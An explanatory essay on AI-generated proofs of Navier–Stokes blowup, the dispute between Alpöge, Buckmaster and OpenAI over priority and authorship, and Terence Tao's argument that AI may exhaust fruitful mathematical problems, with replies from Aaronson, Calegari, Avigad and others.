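The hard part of the proof is at the edge of the core. Inside the core, the main terms of the equation balance. Far outside it, the fluid circles the axis, more slowly with distance, and needs no force to keep doing so. In the ring between, this background flow satisfies the equation only with an added force, which would grow without limit. The agents filled the ring with ripples, or pulses, that supply this force from within the fluid.

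A tiny outside force starts each pulse, which then grows by taking energy from the difference in speed between neighbouring layers. The velocity of a pulse averages to zero around the ring, but the momentum it transports need not. If fluid moving outwards spins a little faster than average and fluid moving inwards spins a little slower, the net effect is to move angular momentum outwards, because the outgoing fluid carries more of it than the incoming fluid. The proof combines two families of pulses that carry angular and vertical momentum in different proportions, so together they can supply the right amount of each. The difference in speed that feeds a pulse also shortens its wavelength, until viscosity damps it out. Finer pulses replace it as the moment of breakdown approaches. Further corrections remove what is still infinite, and the remaining force is smooth right through that moment.

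OpenAI's Lean version of this argument runs to about 230,000 lines, by Liu's count. According to *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), the code often puts stronger conditions on the derivatives of certain functions than the written proof does, and its version of an estimate in Lemma 8.6 is weaker. A mismatch in an intermediate lemma does not undermine the theorem that Lean has checked, but it does mean that compiling the code does not establish that every line of the written proof is correct.

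Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University have since worked through the written argument as well, first in a two-part exposition. On 27 November they posted a shorter proof of the same result, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026). It drops several stages of the original construction and replaces the long series of corrections to the pulses with a single equation to solve at each scale. It also shows that if the fluid is already moving at the start, the force can be as small as one likes. The force alone therefore does not cause the blowup, although the argument does not allow the force to be exactly zero.

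### What Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved

The proofs that Alpöge and Buckmaster released on 7 September concern simpler equations. They establish blowup with a smooth outside force for the Euler equations, the Boussinesq equations (in which buoyancy drives the flow) and the equations for a fluid seeping through a porous material. Alpöge and Buckmaster had not solved the prize problem, but they believed they also had a proof for a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity. They held it back because Lean had not finished checking it.

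Buckmaster credited the basic idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing blowups with an outside force. Buckmaster had explained the proof to Tao by phone, and Tao summarised their method on the night of the release. The method starts with a smooth flow and repeatedly adds small, localised ripples of increasing frequency. The existing flow amplifies each new ripple exponentially until that ripple dominates the flow, just in time for the next one. Earlier work had needed a force that was not fully smooth, and Tao called making it smooth for Euler and other key equations "a remarkable achievement".

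AI had done much of this work too. For the paper on porous media, written with Matei Coiculescu, the team used Claude to identify the key elements of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's earlier proof and reproduce the argument. According to *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), they then added their own ideas and had Claude and Codex write most of the text, keep track of constants and translate the proof into Lean. The Euler proof was harder to read. Buckmaster called the first version Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read, and he apologised for the released write-up, which he described as "AI slop". The two had planned to spend weeks making it readable.

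As stated, the Euler result that OpenAI's agents had found while working on Navier–Stokes is stronger than Alpöge and Buckmaster's. It gives a smooth initial flow that breaks down with no outside force, which Alpöge and Buckmaster had not achieved.

### From 15 August to 8 September

The dates matter to the dispute. Those in the middle column of the table come from Buckmaster, as does the account of the exchanges on 3, 4 and 6 September. Most of the dates in the right column come from OpenAI.

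| Date | Alpöge and Buckmaster | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Obtain forced blowup for Boussinesq and Euler after nearly a year of work | — |
| 22 August | Verify the proof in Lean and start rewriting it | — |
| 28 August | — | Starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | — | Hears that two Millennium problems have been solved; launches its agents |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI | The mathematician replies, asks for details and offers computing power |
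| 4 September | Buckmaster proposes to talk the following week | Asks to meet that day |
| 5 September | — | Agents find the forced Navier–Stokes blowup |
| 6 September | Buckmaster has two calls with OpenAI and declines its proposals | Finishes the Lean verification; proposes a coordinated release |
| 7 September | Release three results, with a statement by Buckmaster | — |
| 8 September | — | Publishes its proof |

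The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort was wrong. AI had not solved any Millennium problem by 1 September, and OpenAI learned only in its talks with Buckmaster that his result with Alpöge concerned the forced Euler equations, not Navier–Stokes. The company had therefore spent millions of dollars racing against a proof that did not exist. It also had little hope of winning. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said of the Millennium problems, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

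According to OpenAI, the researchers moved their resources to Navier–Stokes only after seeing the Euler solution, which had taken about 50 hours. The Navier–Stokes answer came 88 hours after the first launch, so the concentrated effort lasted at most 38 hours. During the run, the researchers also switched the agents to a further trained version of the model. The agents sent each other 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes. At the public prices Willison used for his estimate, the tokens they produced for this problem would cost about 6.5 million dollars, in line with OpenAI's own estimate.

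Some press reports differ from this account. The Pioneer, for example, describes one effort that grew from roughly 100 agents to 10,000. OpenAI's own page, the better source, describes two efforts, in which roughly 100 agents solved Euler and a group of 10,000 later solved Navier–Stokes.

### Buckmaster's questions and OpenAI's replies

Buckmaster wanted to know when OpenAI had sent its first prompt. He says the company gave him no direct answer for some time, but eventually agreed that it had done so within the previous few days, after information about his work had reached it. OpenAI confirmed this order of events in its announcement. Its effort began on 1 September in response to a rumour that it later realised was about Alpöge and Buckmaster.

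They still disagree about how much OpenAI knew. Alpöge had received tips that somebody had passed on information about their progress. Buckmaster became suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's proof used a smooth external force, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had introduced that approach and almost nobody else he knew was pursuing it. He did not believe a model would arrive at it within days from the problem statement alone. OpenAI says it gave separate groups of agents all four official versions of the problem. Versions C and D explicitly mention the force, so agents working on them would have encountered the idea without a leak. This explanation is plausible but doesn't rule out a tip.

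The proofs provide some evidence in OpenAI's favour. Both constructions use a background flow to amplify small ripples. In Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method, as Tao describes it, the ripples barely act back on the larger flow, whereas OpenAI's pulses are designed to act back on it and repair its momentum balance. But OpenAI does not mention either mathematician in its paper's section on previous work, even though they had made blowup with an outside force a serious line of research. Córdoba told Scientific American that the two of them were "a little bit in shock".

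Buckmaster also objected to how OpenAI had described the role of people in the work. He says that Sébastien Bubeck told Alpöge there was "very little human input", and that Buckmaster was shown a prompt and told that the model had been given only the problem statement. During the calls it came out that a team had worked on the problem, had started the model on easier questions and had used Codex to write the prompt. OpenAI's announcement two days later described in detail how the team had steered the model, so this point is no longer in dispute.

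The most serious question is whether OpenAI used Alpöge and Buckmaster's data. They had put all their drafts into Codex, an OpenAI product that Buckmaster was paying for from his research funds. He asked whether the new model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. "I was told the model did not look up user data," he wrote. He asked again about training and got no answer. He added that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone.

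OpenAI replied publicly the next day. It said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

That concession matters because removing names from a draft proof leaves the mathematics intact. The dates also leave open the possibility that Alpöge and Buckmaster's drafts were in the training data, since they had their Euler proof 13 days before OpenAI began training the new model, but none of this shows that the drafts were included. OpenAI points out that the proofs differ significantly and that even the Euler results are not the same, which is good evidence against copying but weaker evidence against a subtler influence. A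 model might have learned from the drafts that a smooth force was worth trying and then found its own way to use one. Comparing the finished proofs would not reveal that, but OpenAI's training records might.

The argument over authorship was more personal. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI offered two options on 6 September. Either he and Alpöge would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post the Navier–Stokes result the next day, or Buckmaster alone would write up the Navier–Stokes result and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had found it. He says that Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be left out as an author and called it annoying that Alpöge worked at Anthropic. When Buckmaster said he would go public, someone on the call asked why he would ruin his career.

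OpenAI's version is milder. It says it offered the pair a concurrent release, a joint announcement recognising their priority, and a look at its prompts and later the proof. It does not address the alleged exclusion of Alpöge, which would have been from a paper about OpenAI's own result. No one has shown that either Alpöge or Buckmaster contributed to that result, so a concern for accurate authorship cannot explain why OpenAI would include Buckmaster but exclude Alpöge.

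The two accounts also differ on who made contact first. OpenAI says it contacted the pair after completing its project on 6 September. Buckmaster says he had written to the company three days earlier, while the agents were still running, to say that he and Alpöge would soon post their work. The company suggested in reply that details would help to avoid competing. He gave none, and OpenAI carried on. A little more trust on either side might have prevented the clash at that point.

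Anthropic's part was small if Buckmaster is right that the collaboration was purely personal and that neither employer was officially involved. The rumour had credited Anthropic with the breakthrough, and Buckmaster had written to OpenAI partly to correct it.

Both sides agree that OpenAI started because of a rumour about Alpöge and Buckmaster, that the pair have priority on forced Euler, and that OpenAI's system produced the forced Navier–Stokes proof. Willison, who read both accounts on the day, concluded that OpenAI saw a chance to show off its latest model and did not think hard about how it would look to scoop people who had been using its products on the problem for most of a year. That reading does not assume that anyone stole data, and it fits everything the two sides agree on. Tao drew a different lesson about the supply of good problems.

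### The unforced problem and the prize

Alpöge and Buckmaster returned on 20 November with a 79-page paper on the version of the problem that most experts had cared about. It gives a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force, both in infinite space and in the periodic setting. This contradicts versions A and B, and it also gives another proof of C and D, since the force in those versions can be zero. Their flow repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales as it approaches the breakdown.

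The proof depends on a particular flow profile, which the authors found numerically and outsiders could not yet examine. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, their Lean library of roughly 600,000 lines assumes that this profile exists and derives the blowup from it. Lean has therefore checked the derivation but not the profile. The authors published only a cryptographic hash of the numerical data, a short fingerprint with which anyone can later confirm that the file has not changed, and promised the file itself soon. A separate computation with guaranteed error bounds was also unpublished. Liu reports that the numerical part was still missing when he wrote his notes in November.

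The paper came out unpolished because of what had happened in September. "After last time, we couldn't risk waiting," Buckmaster wrote on Mastodon. On the same day, the team and Coiculescu posted a proof of unforced blowup for the Euler equations, this one written for people to read.

No one has yet received the million-dollar prize, and OpenAI said from the start that it did not intend to claim it. The Clay Mathematics Institute published its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) on 11 September and, prompted by the Riemann proof, a *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) on 4 December. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* reports that the institute's rules require publication in an approved academic outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance among mathematicians. Even if a journal had published OpenAI's proof on the day of the announcement,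 the institute could not have awarded the prize for it before September 2028.

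## Tao's argument that good problems are running short

Tao posted his warning on Mastodon within hours of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, in a thread of four short posts. He began by recalling that, shortly before the announcement, he had compared solving good problems to non-renewable mining. He had also written on 3 September about what an AI solution of Navier–Stokes could do to the study of fluids.

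In that earlier post, Tao valued the problem for the further advances that work on it could bring, not for its use in engineering. Computational fluid dynamics is a mature subject, and its users know where it works and where it fails. A proof that smooth flows always stay smooth, or an example of one that does not, would hardly change how anyone forecasts the weather.

Mathematicians rarely write such benefits down as goals. In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, a talk he gave earlier in 2026, Tao separates a project's explicit goal, proving a conjecture, from a longer list of implicit ones. The authors also want to learn how the proof connects to past work, which technique deals with which difficulty, and what the natural next questions are. They and the readers of their paper become better at solving problems. Anyone who found a proof by hand met most of these goals along the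 way, so nobody had to ask for them separately.

### The argument step by step

Written out as premises, the September argument runs like this:

1. Mathematicians can pose infinitely many open problems, but few are fruitful, meaning that work on them is likely to produce methods, insights or further questions.
2. Mathematicians find the fruitful ones by reading what Tao calls the difficulty landscape, a field's shared sense of which questions are easy, which are hard but within reach, and which are hopeless with known methods.
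3. Powerful methods have flattened parts of this landscape before, by making many hard questions easy. Those methods had visible limits, and new fruitful problems lay beyond them.
4. AI has flattened the landscape in many areas without showing such a limit, partly because the technology changes so quickly and partly because companies do not disclose their failures or their methods.
5. Finding a promising problem has therefore become the scarce step in research.
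6. A mere rumour that somebody is working on a promising problem can now set off a huge AI effort that solves it before the original project has yielded all it could.

Tao concludes that fruitful problems may become scarce. Whether they do depends on how fast people and machines solve them and how fast mathematicians find new ones, but he gives no figure for either rate.

An invented example shows how faster solving and a smaller supply of new problems interact. Suppose a field has 200 fruitful problems, and its members solve ten a year and find ten new ones. If AI raises the number solved to 50, the stock shrinks by 40 a year and is gone in five years. If the flattened landscape also halves the number of new problems, the stock lasts about four and a half years, only slightly less. The larger difference comes after the stock is gone, when the field can solve only the problems it finds each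 year, which is ten in the first case and five in the second.

The premises therefore support Tao's comparison with water better than "non-renewable," which is a little too strong. They describe a stock of problems that mathematicians used to replenish and a reason why replenishing it has become harder.

### Few questions are fruitful, and it is hard to tell which

Tao compares the shortage of good problems to a country running short of drinking water while surrounded by a massive ocean. His example of a useless question is what the 10^(10^10)th digit of pi is. Its position is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros, and no known method could get that far. Even if somebody learned that the digit was a 7, nothing would follow from it. Other questions are useless because they are so easy that nobody learns anything from answering them.

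Hardly anyone would dispute that good problems are rare. Even Erdős, who had a great talent for asking questions, seldom asked one as good as the unit-distance problem, which Quanta Magazine singles out as both simple to explain and mathematically deep.

Telling the two kinds of question apart is much harder. In 1816 Carl Friedrich Gauss wrote that Fermat's Last Theorem did not interest him because he "could easily lay down a multitude of such propositions" that nobody could prove or refute. Tao says the same about the digits of pi, but Gauss was wrong about Fermat's theorem. Attempts to prove it helped create algebraic number theory, whose tools OpenAI's model used on the unit-distance problem.

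Mathematicians also disagree about what they are looking for. In Quanta Magazine's *What Makes for ‘Good’ Mathematics?*, Tao recalls being shocked as a graduate student to realise that no central authority hands out problems. Some of the mathematicians he listened to cared about applications, some cared about beauty, and others wanted the hardest challenge they could find. It can also take a very long time to establish that an idea is good. *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*, a March 2026 interview with Tao on the Dwarkesh Podcast, gives the example of astronomy, where confirming a correct idea about the solar system could take decades or even millennia, and the better theory sometimes made worse predictions in the meantime.

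If problems are like that too, nobody can count the fruitful ones now, and some that look unpromising may be among them. That supports Tao's critics less than it seems to, because a doctoral student has to choose a topic this year, and knowing that some dull-looking question will matter in two centuries doesn't help her choose.

A mathematician can use the difficulty landscape to choose a problem. She wants one just beyond what people can already do, because the attempt will then force her to invent something and has some chance of success. To find one, she needs to know what others have tried and how far they got.

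Experts also misjudge problems. David Hilbert's list of 23 problems, published in 1900, is the most famous in mathematics, but Scientific American's *Hilbert Walked so the Clay Mathematics Institute Could Run* compares it to a term paper by a student who forgot the deadline. Someone had already solved the third problem without publishing the solution, and Max Dehn solved it again very soon after Hilbert posed it. Some mathematicians consider the fourth too vague to have a solution. Hilbert's list was still very useful, so Tao's premise does not require anyone to judge problems perfectly.

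Good problems take time to establish, because the best evidence that a problem is hard is that able people have failed to solve it for decades. A new problem has no such record, so if Navier–Stokes is solved, nobody can quickly replace it.

### A method that showed where it stopped

Sieve theory, one of Tao's own subjects, is a good example of a method with a visible limit. The oldest sieve finds prime numbers by crossing out the multiples of 2, then of 3, then of 5, and so on. From 1915 the Norwegian mathematician Viggo Brun developed this into a way of approaching questions that had seemed hopeless, such as whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Brun proved that infinitely many pairs of numbers differ by 2 and have at most nine prime factors each. Others sharpened the method, and in 1973 Chen Jingrun published a proof that for infinitely many primes p, the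 number p + 2 has at most two prime factors. To prove that there are infinitely many such pairs of primes, he would have needed to reduce the two factors to one.

Atle Selberg had explained in 1949 why sieves alone would not take that last step. A sieve uses essentially only the shares of a set of numbers that are divisible by 2, by 3, by 5 and so on. Among the whole numbers with an even number of prime factors, such as 6 (2 × 3) and 24 (2 × 2 × 2 × 3), about half are divisible by 2, about a third by 3, and so on. The numbers with an odd number of prime factors have the same shares, so a sieve cannot distinguish the two sets. Every prime is in the odd set, because a prime has exactly one prime factor. But a sieve alone cannot prove that the odd set contains a prime, because the same proof would apply to the even set, which contains none.

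Number theorists call this the parity problem. It led them to stop refining the sieve and look for further information that would separate numbers with an odd number of prime factors from those with an even number. In the 1990s John Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec supplied such information in one case and proved that infinitely many primes have the form a² + b⁴. The limit can be precise. In 2014 a collaboration led by Tao showed that sieves, assuming a strong unproved conjecture, give infinitely many pairs of primes at most 6 apart, and that sieves alone can never reduce this gap to 4 or 2.

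So sieves made many questions easy and then led mathematicians to the next good one, as Tao's third premise requires. But their history also weakens his contrast with AI. For the 34 years between Brun's first paper and Selberg's explanation, nobody could say exactly what the limits of sieves were. Tao wrote his thread less than four months after OpenAI's model refuted the unit-distance conjecture. Perhaps AI has limits as instructive as the parity problem and nobody has had time to find them. On the other hand, mathematicians had time to wait for Selberg's explanation, because no sieve ever settled several hundred problems in a day, as OpenAI's release of 6 October did.

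### Whether anyone can see the limits of AI

Tao writes that problems too hard for AI certainly exist, since there is no upper bound on difficulty and some questions are undecidable. But he complains that no clear frontier separates these from the problems AI can solve. A problem that is too hard for AI also may not be worth anyone's time, as the digit of pi shows.

Some mathematicians do think they can see a frontier. After OpenAI's October release, which he called a watershed, the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote a guest post for Tao's blog titled *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* (2026). He wrote that the more than 700 papers had made "barely a dent" in the general problems at the centre of the Langlands programme, a vast set of conjectures connecting number theory with the study of symmetry. He added that even solving the entire programme would not finish number theory,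 just as the periodic table did not finish chemistry.

The second remark seriously challenges the idea of a shortage, because it implies that a field's best-known problems can be solved while most of its work remains. The first is weaker evidence than it looks, because a gap in OpenAI's list of successes indicates a limit only if we know what the company attempted. Its agents may have worked on the Langlands programme for weeks and failed, or nobody may have asked them to try.

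This is why Tao blames the companies' silence about failures. His complaint about methods was already a little out of date when he posted it, since OpenAI had described its Navier–Stokes run in some detail that day. A report on its attempts at the other Millennium problems would have shown where the agents got stuck, and mathematicians might have learned from it which ideas were missing.

Such reports may be of limited help. Unlike Selberg's limit, which is a theorem about every sieve of a certain kind, a failed run shows only what one model could do with one budget, and next month's model may succeed. On 10 August, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician who concluded from this that the hypothesis was out of AI's reach would have been shown wrong 102 days later.

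Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which describes a public collection of open problems for testing AI, includes a mathematician's forecast that each new model will bring new classes of problem within reach, so that solutions arrive in batches separated by long quiet periods. If he is right, mathematicians could use the quiet periods to take stock of the open problems, provided there is enough time to choose one and work on it.

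Publishing negative results would remove one of Tao's two reasons for saying that AI has no visible limit, but the other, the speed of change, would remain. It would also make promising problems somewhat easier to find. It would not reduce the danger from rumours, and could increase it. Problems that one company's model had narrowly failed to solve would be excellent targets for another company, much as Anthropic learned what to try next from OpenAI's unit-distance result.

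### Scarce problems and the rumour of September

In March, Tao expected choosing problems to become the scarce skill, and he sounded cheerful about it. According to OpenAI's *AI is ready for primetime in math and theoretical physics* (2026), he hoped for broader collaboration and more leadership from junior mathematicians. By September he was calling the identification of a promising problem a "scarce and precious resource". Unlike the skill of choosing problems, a promising problem loses much of its value to its finder once a company with ten thousand agents hears about it.

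Tao's claim that finding problems is now the scarce step is partly a prediction. Proofs had clearly become easier to get for the problems that OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen to attack. Tao extends this to research in general, but most mathematicians did not have an internal model or several million dollars of computing, and still had to find their own proofs.

Tao's remarks about rumours rest on a single well-documented case, OpenAI's September run. It is less clear whether that run limited what Alpöge and Buckmaster's project could achieve. They lost the time to make their proofs readable, but in November they still produced a proof for the unforced problem. The September run therefore left work to do on Navier–Stokes, at least for the two people with the best claim to have been scooped.

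Tao also suggests that incentives "may now be pointing" towards keeping promising ideas private. That would worsen the shortage, because a landscape is shared only if people talk about what they have tried.

### What Tao says about the companies

The idea of a contest between OpenAI and Anthropic comes largely from press coverage. When Tao writes about undisclosed failures and rumours, he refers to "AI companies" and names none. He comes closest to describing a race between them in a post of 5 September, where he proposed that they compete to be first with a new insight instead of a new solution (Tao, 2026). The proposal assumes that they were already competing over solutions. In his thread three days later, he describes a race between a company and the researchers whose work the rumour is about.

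*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September, contains a declaration that Tao signed with 24 other Fields medallists. The signatories wrote that the push by "AI companies" to solve mathematical problems as a benchmark harms the science and its community. The Economist named OpenAI in the headline of its article about the declaration.

Tao's argument would hold for a single company that had enough money and acted on rumours. Rivalry makes a company more likely to act on them. OpenAI might have been slower to launch its agents if the rumour had credited two professors instead of Anthropic. This is an inference from the events of September that Tao does not make in his thread.

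In the thread, Tao criticises the "indiscriminate use of powerful solution-extraction tools", which he thinks gets problems solved at the expense of the ecosystem that produces new ones. He does not ask mathematicians to give up AI.

### "Math 2.0"

Tao restated his view in a public lecture at Caltech on 9 October, three days after OpenAI's large release. He had planned the lecture more than a year earlier as "Machine Assisted Proof", but changed it significantly because of recent events. In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) summarises it in three stages. Math 1.0 is mathematics as it used to be. The present stage results from what he calls an "excessive emphasis" on having AI solve open problems. In Math 2.0, the future he would like to see, AI tools help sustain the community of mathematicians and the role of mathematical understanding in applications.

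In an earlier post, Tao had described the change from the first stage to the second as a move from an era of proof scarcity to an era of proof abundance, and wrote that the culture of mathematics had not adapted. He divided work on a problem into generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it, and saw a growing mismatch between the three. An early sign was the response to First Proof, a challenge that tested AI on research problems and drew far more plausible solutions than experts or automated tools could readily check or absorb.

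The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came six weeks after the lecture, shows how large the mismatch can get. Verifying it took a day, and by then mathematicians had barely begun to digest it.

While proofs were scarce, solving problems was a fair measure of understanding, because people could seldom prove something they did not understand. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, wrote about this in *If math is more than proof*, a September guest post on Tao's blog. According to Sanderson (2026), many mathematicians now hold that proofs were always a proxy for the true goal, human understanding, and that the proxy loses its value when machines can supply proofs without that understanding.

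The medallists' complaint about benchmarks is closely related. Mathematicians used to take a solved problem as evidence that somebody had understood something new, but companies take it as evidence that their models are capable. A model can now solve a problem without anyone understanding anything new, so a company can do very well by its own measure while giving mathematicians little of what they wanted from the problem.

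This version of the argument does not depend on problems running short, because machines could produce proofs faster than people could digest them even if fruitful problems were endless. Clear machine proofs would not by themselves end the shortage that Tao described in September, since mathematicians could understand every proof and still not know which problems the next model would leave unsolved. Someone who thinks there will always be plenty of good problems, perhaps because AI will learn to pose them, can therefore reject the September thread and still agree with what Tao said at Caltech.

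## The case for solving as many problems as possible

When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, it said it works on open problems to show people how fast AI is advancing, to help scientists and to test a new model. Many mathematicians and computer scientists, including some who think OpenAI behaved badly, welcome the results for their own reasons.

### What the laboratories want from open problems

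OpenAI wrote that the public should know how quickly AI is advancing and what the next models will be like. The best argument for this rests on an observation by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026). In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, he writes that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said that the time to panic about AI would come when it solved major mathematical problems, perhaps even the Millennium problems. A company that kept quiet about such a result would be hiding the sign that these sceptics would have watched for.

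Aaronson doubts that the sign will have much effect. He complains of people who respond to each advance by insisting that nobody ever said it was impossible, and who say they will take notice of the next one. Informing the public is also a better reason for announcing one famous result than for releasing hundreds, since few people outside mathematics had heard of most of the problems in OpenAI's October release.

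Open problems also make good tests. A model can do well on an exam because the answers were in its training data, but nobody has written down the answer to a truly open problem. Some problems are listed as open only because nobody has noticed the published answer, as OpenAI learned to its embarrassment in October 2025. OpenAI described its September run as an effort to evaluate its new model. Anthropic seems to have had a similar aim in August, since it called its report on the zeta function *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic had given a more ambitious reason in May, when he spoke of an overhang of discoveries waiting to be made.

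We learn little from a test unless the company also reports its failures. When OpenAI announced ten results in August, its researcher Noam Brown wrote that "we did try other major problems without success" (thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). In October the company published statistics on its attempts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the total at 372 problems out of about 4,000. This partly answers Tao's complaint that companies do not disclose their failures.

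However, testing AI models on open problems uses up good problems. Mathematicians work longest on the problems they value most, so the most informative test problems are often the ones they would most like to keep working on.

OpenAI can help scientists by giving them answers or by giving them the tools to find their own. It promised both in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, its announcement of the October release. The company said it was working to release the model behind the results and would fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI.

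A result from November shows what the tools can do. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song found a faster way to compute a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their method takes time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices, which researchers had wanted for decades. Aaronson (2026), *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three as saying that OpenAI's 6.2 Astra generated the main ideas. AI did most of the creative work here too, but the three researchers understood the problem and went on to verify the argument, simplify it and make it clearer.

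Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had described a similar division of labour in June. He told The Washington Post (2026), which has a content partnership with OpenAI, that AI has an advantage in long proofs because people find it taxing to keep so many things in mind. He saw understanding as the models' weakness.

### Solved problems as a source of new ones

Tao fears that AI will solve fruitful problems faster than mathematicians can find new ones. The most direct answer is that many new problems come from solutions to old ones. Aaronson has no doubt that if mathematicians understood the ideas in OpenAI's October papers, they could use them "to do all sorts of new things", some of them practical.

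One of those papers answers a question that Scott Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. They asked whether a quantum computer could quickly carry out any operation on its quantum bits if it could consult a suitable lookup table, called an oracle. Most experts expected the answer to be no, but OpenAI's model proved that it is yes. Aaronson (2026) notes on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, that the proof gives no efficient way to construct the table. Finding an efficient way could matter for several problems in quantum computing and for decoding the radiation from a black hole. Researchers had little reason to look for one while they believed that the table did not exist.

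Another example is a conjecture by Leslie Valiant, which Anthropic and then OpenAI proved on 23 November. It concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant remains easy to compute as the table grows. Valiant conjectured that the permanent does not, and the new proofs show that, for a table with n rows, the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any polynomial in n. But the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, far more than the minimum the proofs establish, so the number actually needed is still unknown. Researchers had long regarded the conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve.

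Some answers finish a subject. Since 1998, Aaronson had wanted to know how large an advantage quantum computers can have over ordinary ones in a certain kind of task, measured by how many times the computer looks at its input. Researchers had narrowed the largest possible advantage to between a third and a fourth power. OpenAI's result puts it at nearly a fourth power, which he says "finally closes that story".

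Solutions can also reveal connections between problems. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric shape with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. He found the trick, and two papers based on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Someone who knows the trick now has good reason to look for other problems where it might work.

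The number theorist Calegari argues from history, but his example is not entirely reassuring. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein announced a programme to classify the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries. He declared the work complete in 1983, although one case took another two decades. Calegari calls the classification a huge success that was also a failure, because interest in the field declined once its famous problem was solved. Rich questions remained, such as why there is a Monster, a group with about 8 × 10⁵³ elements that belongs to none of the regular families.

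Calegari concludes that mathematicians should not declare a subject finished when AI solves its main problems. They should look for the paths the AI missed, and universities should reward this work when they hire. He is responding to Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist who said that OpenAI had claimed every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public. Calegari can't say much about Duminil-Copin's field, percolation theory, but he thinks the old paths are still there. But group theorists had such paths too, and most mathematicians still turned to other subjects.

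The claim that solutions lead to new problems contradicts Tao's premise that a sudden AI solution cuts off what a project could have yielded. The declaration he signed with other Fields medallists contains a reply. In the past, they write, a community studied the insights in a solution through "a long and arduous process of talks, discussions, simplifications", and AI's ideas will never become "fully alive" unless willing mathematicians develop them (Tao). On this view, new problems come more from people's work on a solution than from the solution itself.

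The two sides therefore disagree about how many new problems a machine solution brings. In the invented field with 200 fruitful problems, members used to solve ten a year and find ten new ones, or one new problem for each solution. If machine solutions bring new problems at the same rate, AI can solve 50 a year and the stock will never shrink. If they bring only half as many, the field finds 25 new problems a year and the stock runs out in eight years.

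Nobody has measured this number, and it may rise as people work through the proofs. Two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, James Maynard of Oxford said that extracting any human understanding from the proof had been very difficult, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Aaronson's prediction also depends on people understanding the October papers, and almost nobody understood them when he made it.

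### Whether good questions can run out

Another answer to Tao is that good questions will never run out. This is a better argument than saying that hard questions will never run out, which Tao had already addressed by comparing useless questions to seawater. Calegari, for example, describes a field's central problems as the natural boundaries of what its members understand, so reaching one gives them new ground to explore.

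Avigad, a logician at Carnegie Mellon University, compares the present change in mathematics to that of the nineteenth century, which was so great that the philosopher Howard Stein called it a second birth. Avigad's main example is Bernhard Riemann. In 1853 Riemann had to offer Carl Friedrich Gauss three topics for a lecture, and Gauss reportedly chose the one Riemann had prepared least. In the lecture, Riemann introduced a way to describe curved spaces without placing them in a larger space. Einstein used this geometry decades later in his theory of gravity.

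Riemann did not get there by choosing a problem of suitable difficulty from a list. Avigad adds, following Matthew Ballard, that nobody could have trained an AI to make Riemann's choices by rewarding success, because the benefits were too diffuse and took too long to appear. Mathematicians can still decide what is interesting. This argument challenges Tao's premise that they find fruitful problems by reading the difficulty landscape. If the best questions come from new concepts, AI can flatten that landscape without leaving mathematicians short of good questions.

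Braverman (2026) argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that most theorems have no direct practical use, so their importance is a value that people assign to them. If someone discovered how to make gold and its price collapsed, nobody would accuse appraisers of unfairly changing their standards. Mathematicians may likewise change what they reward when proofs become easy to produce. Their priorities have changed before, as Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) points out that proving theorems has not always been the most prized activity in mathematics.

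Tao's example of a remote digit of pi shows the limits of this argument. Mathematicians could all agree to care about that digit, but their agreement would not make finding it lead to new methods.

Avigad's example is stronger, but Riemann was one of the greatest mathematicians in history. Avigad says mathematicians ordinarily work quite differently. They try a hard problem, switch to an easier one if they get stuck, solve that, and then vary it. He agrees that AI has disrupted this practice, because it can now easily produce results that would have been respectable publications a year ago. So his essay supports Tao's account of everyday research but also offers hope for the most original kind.

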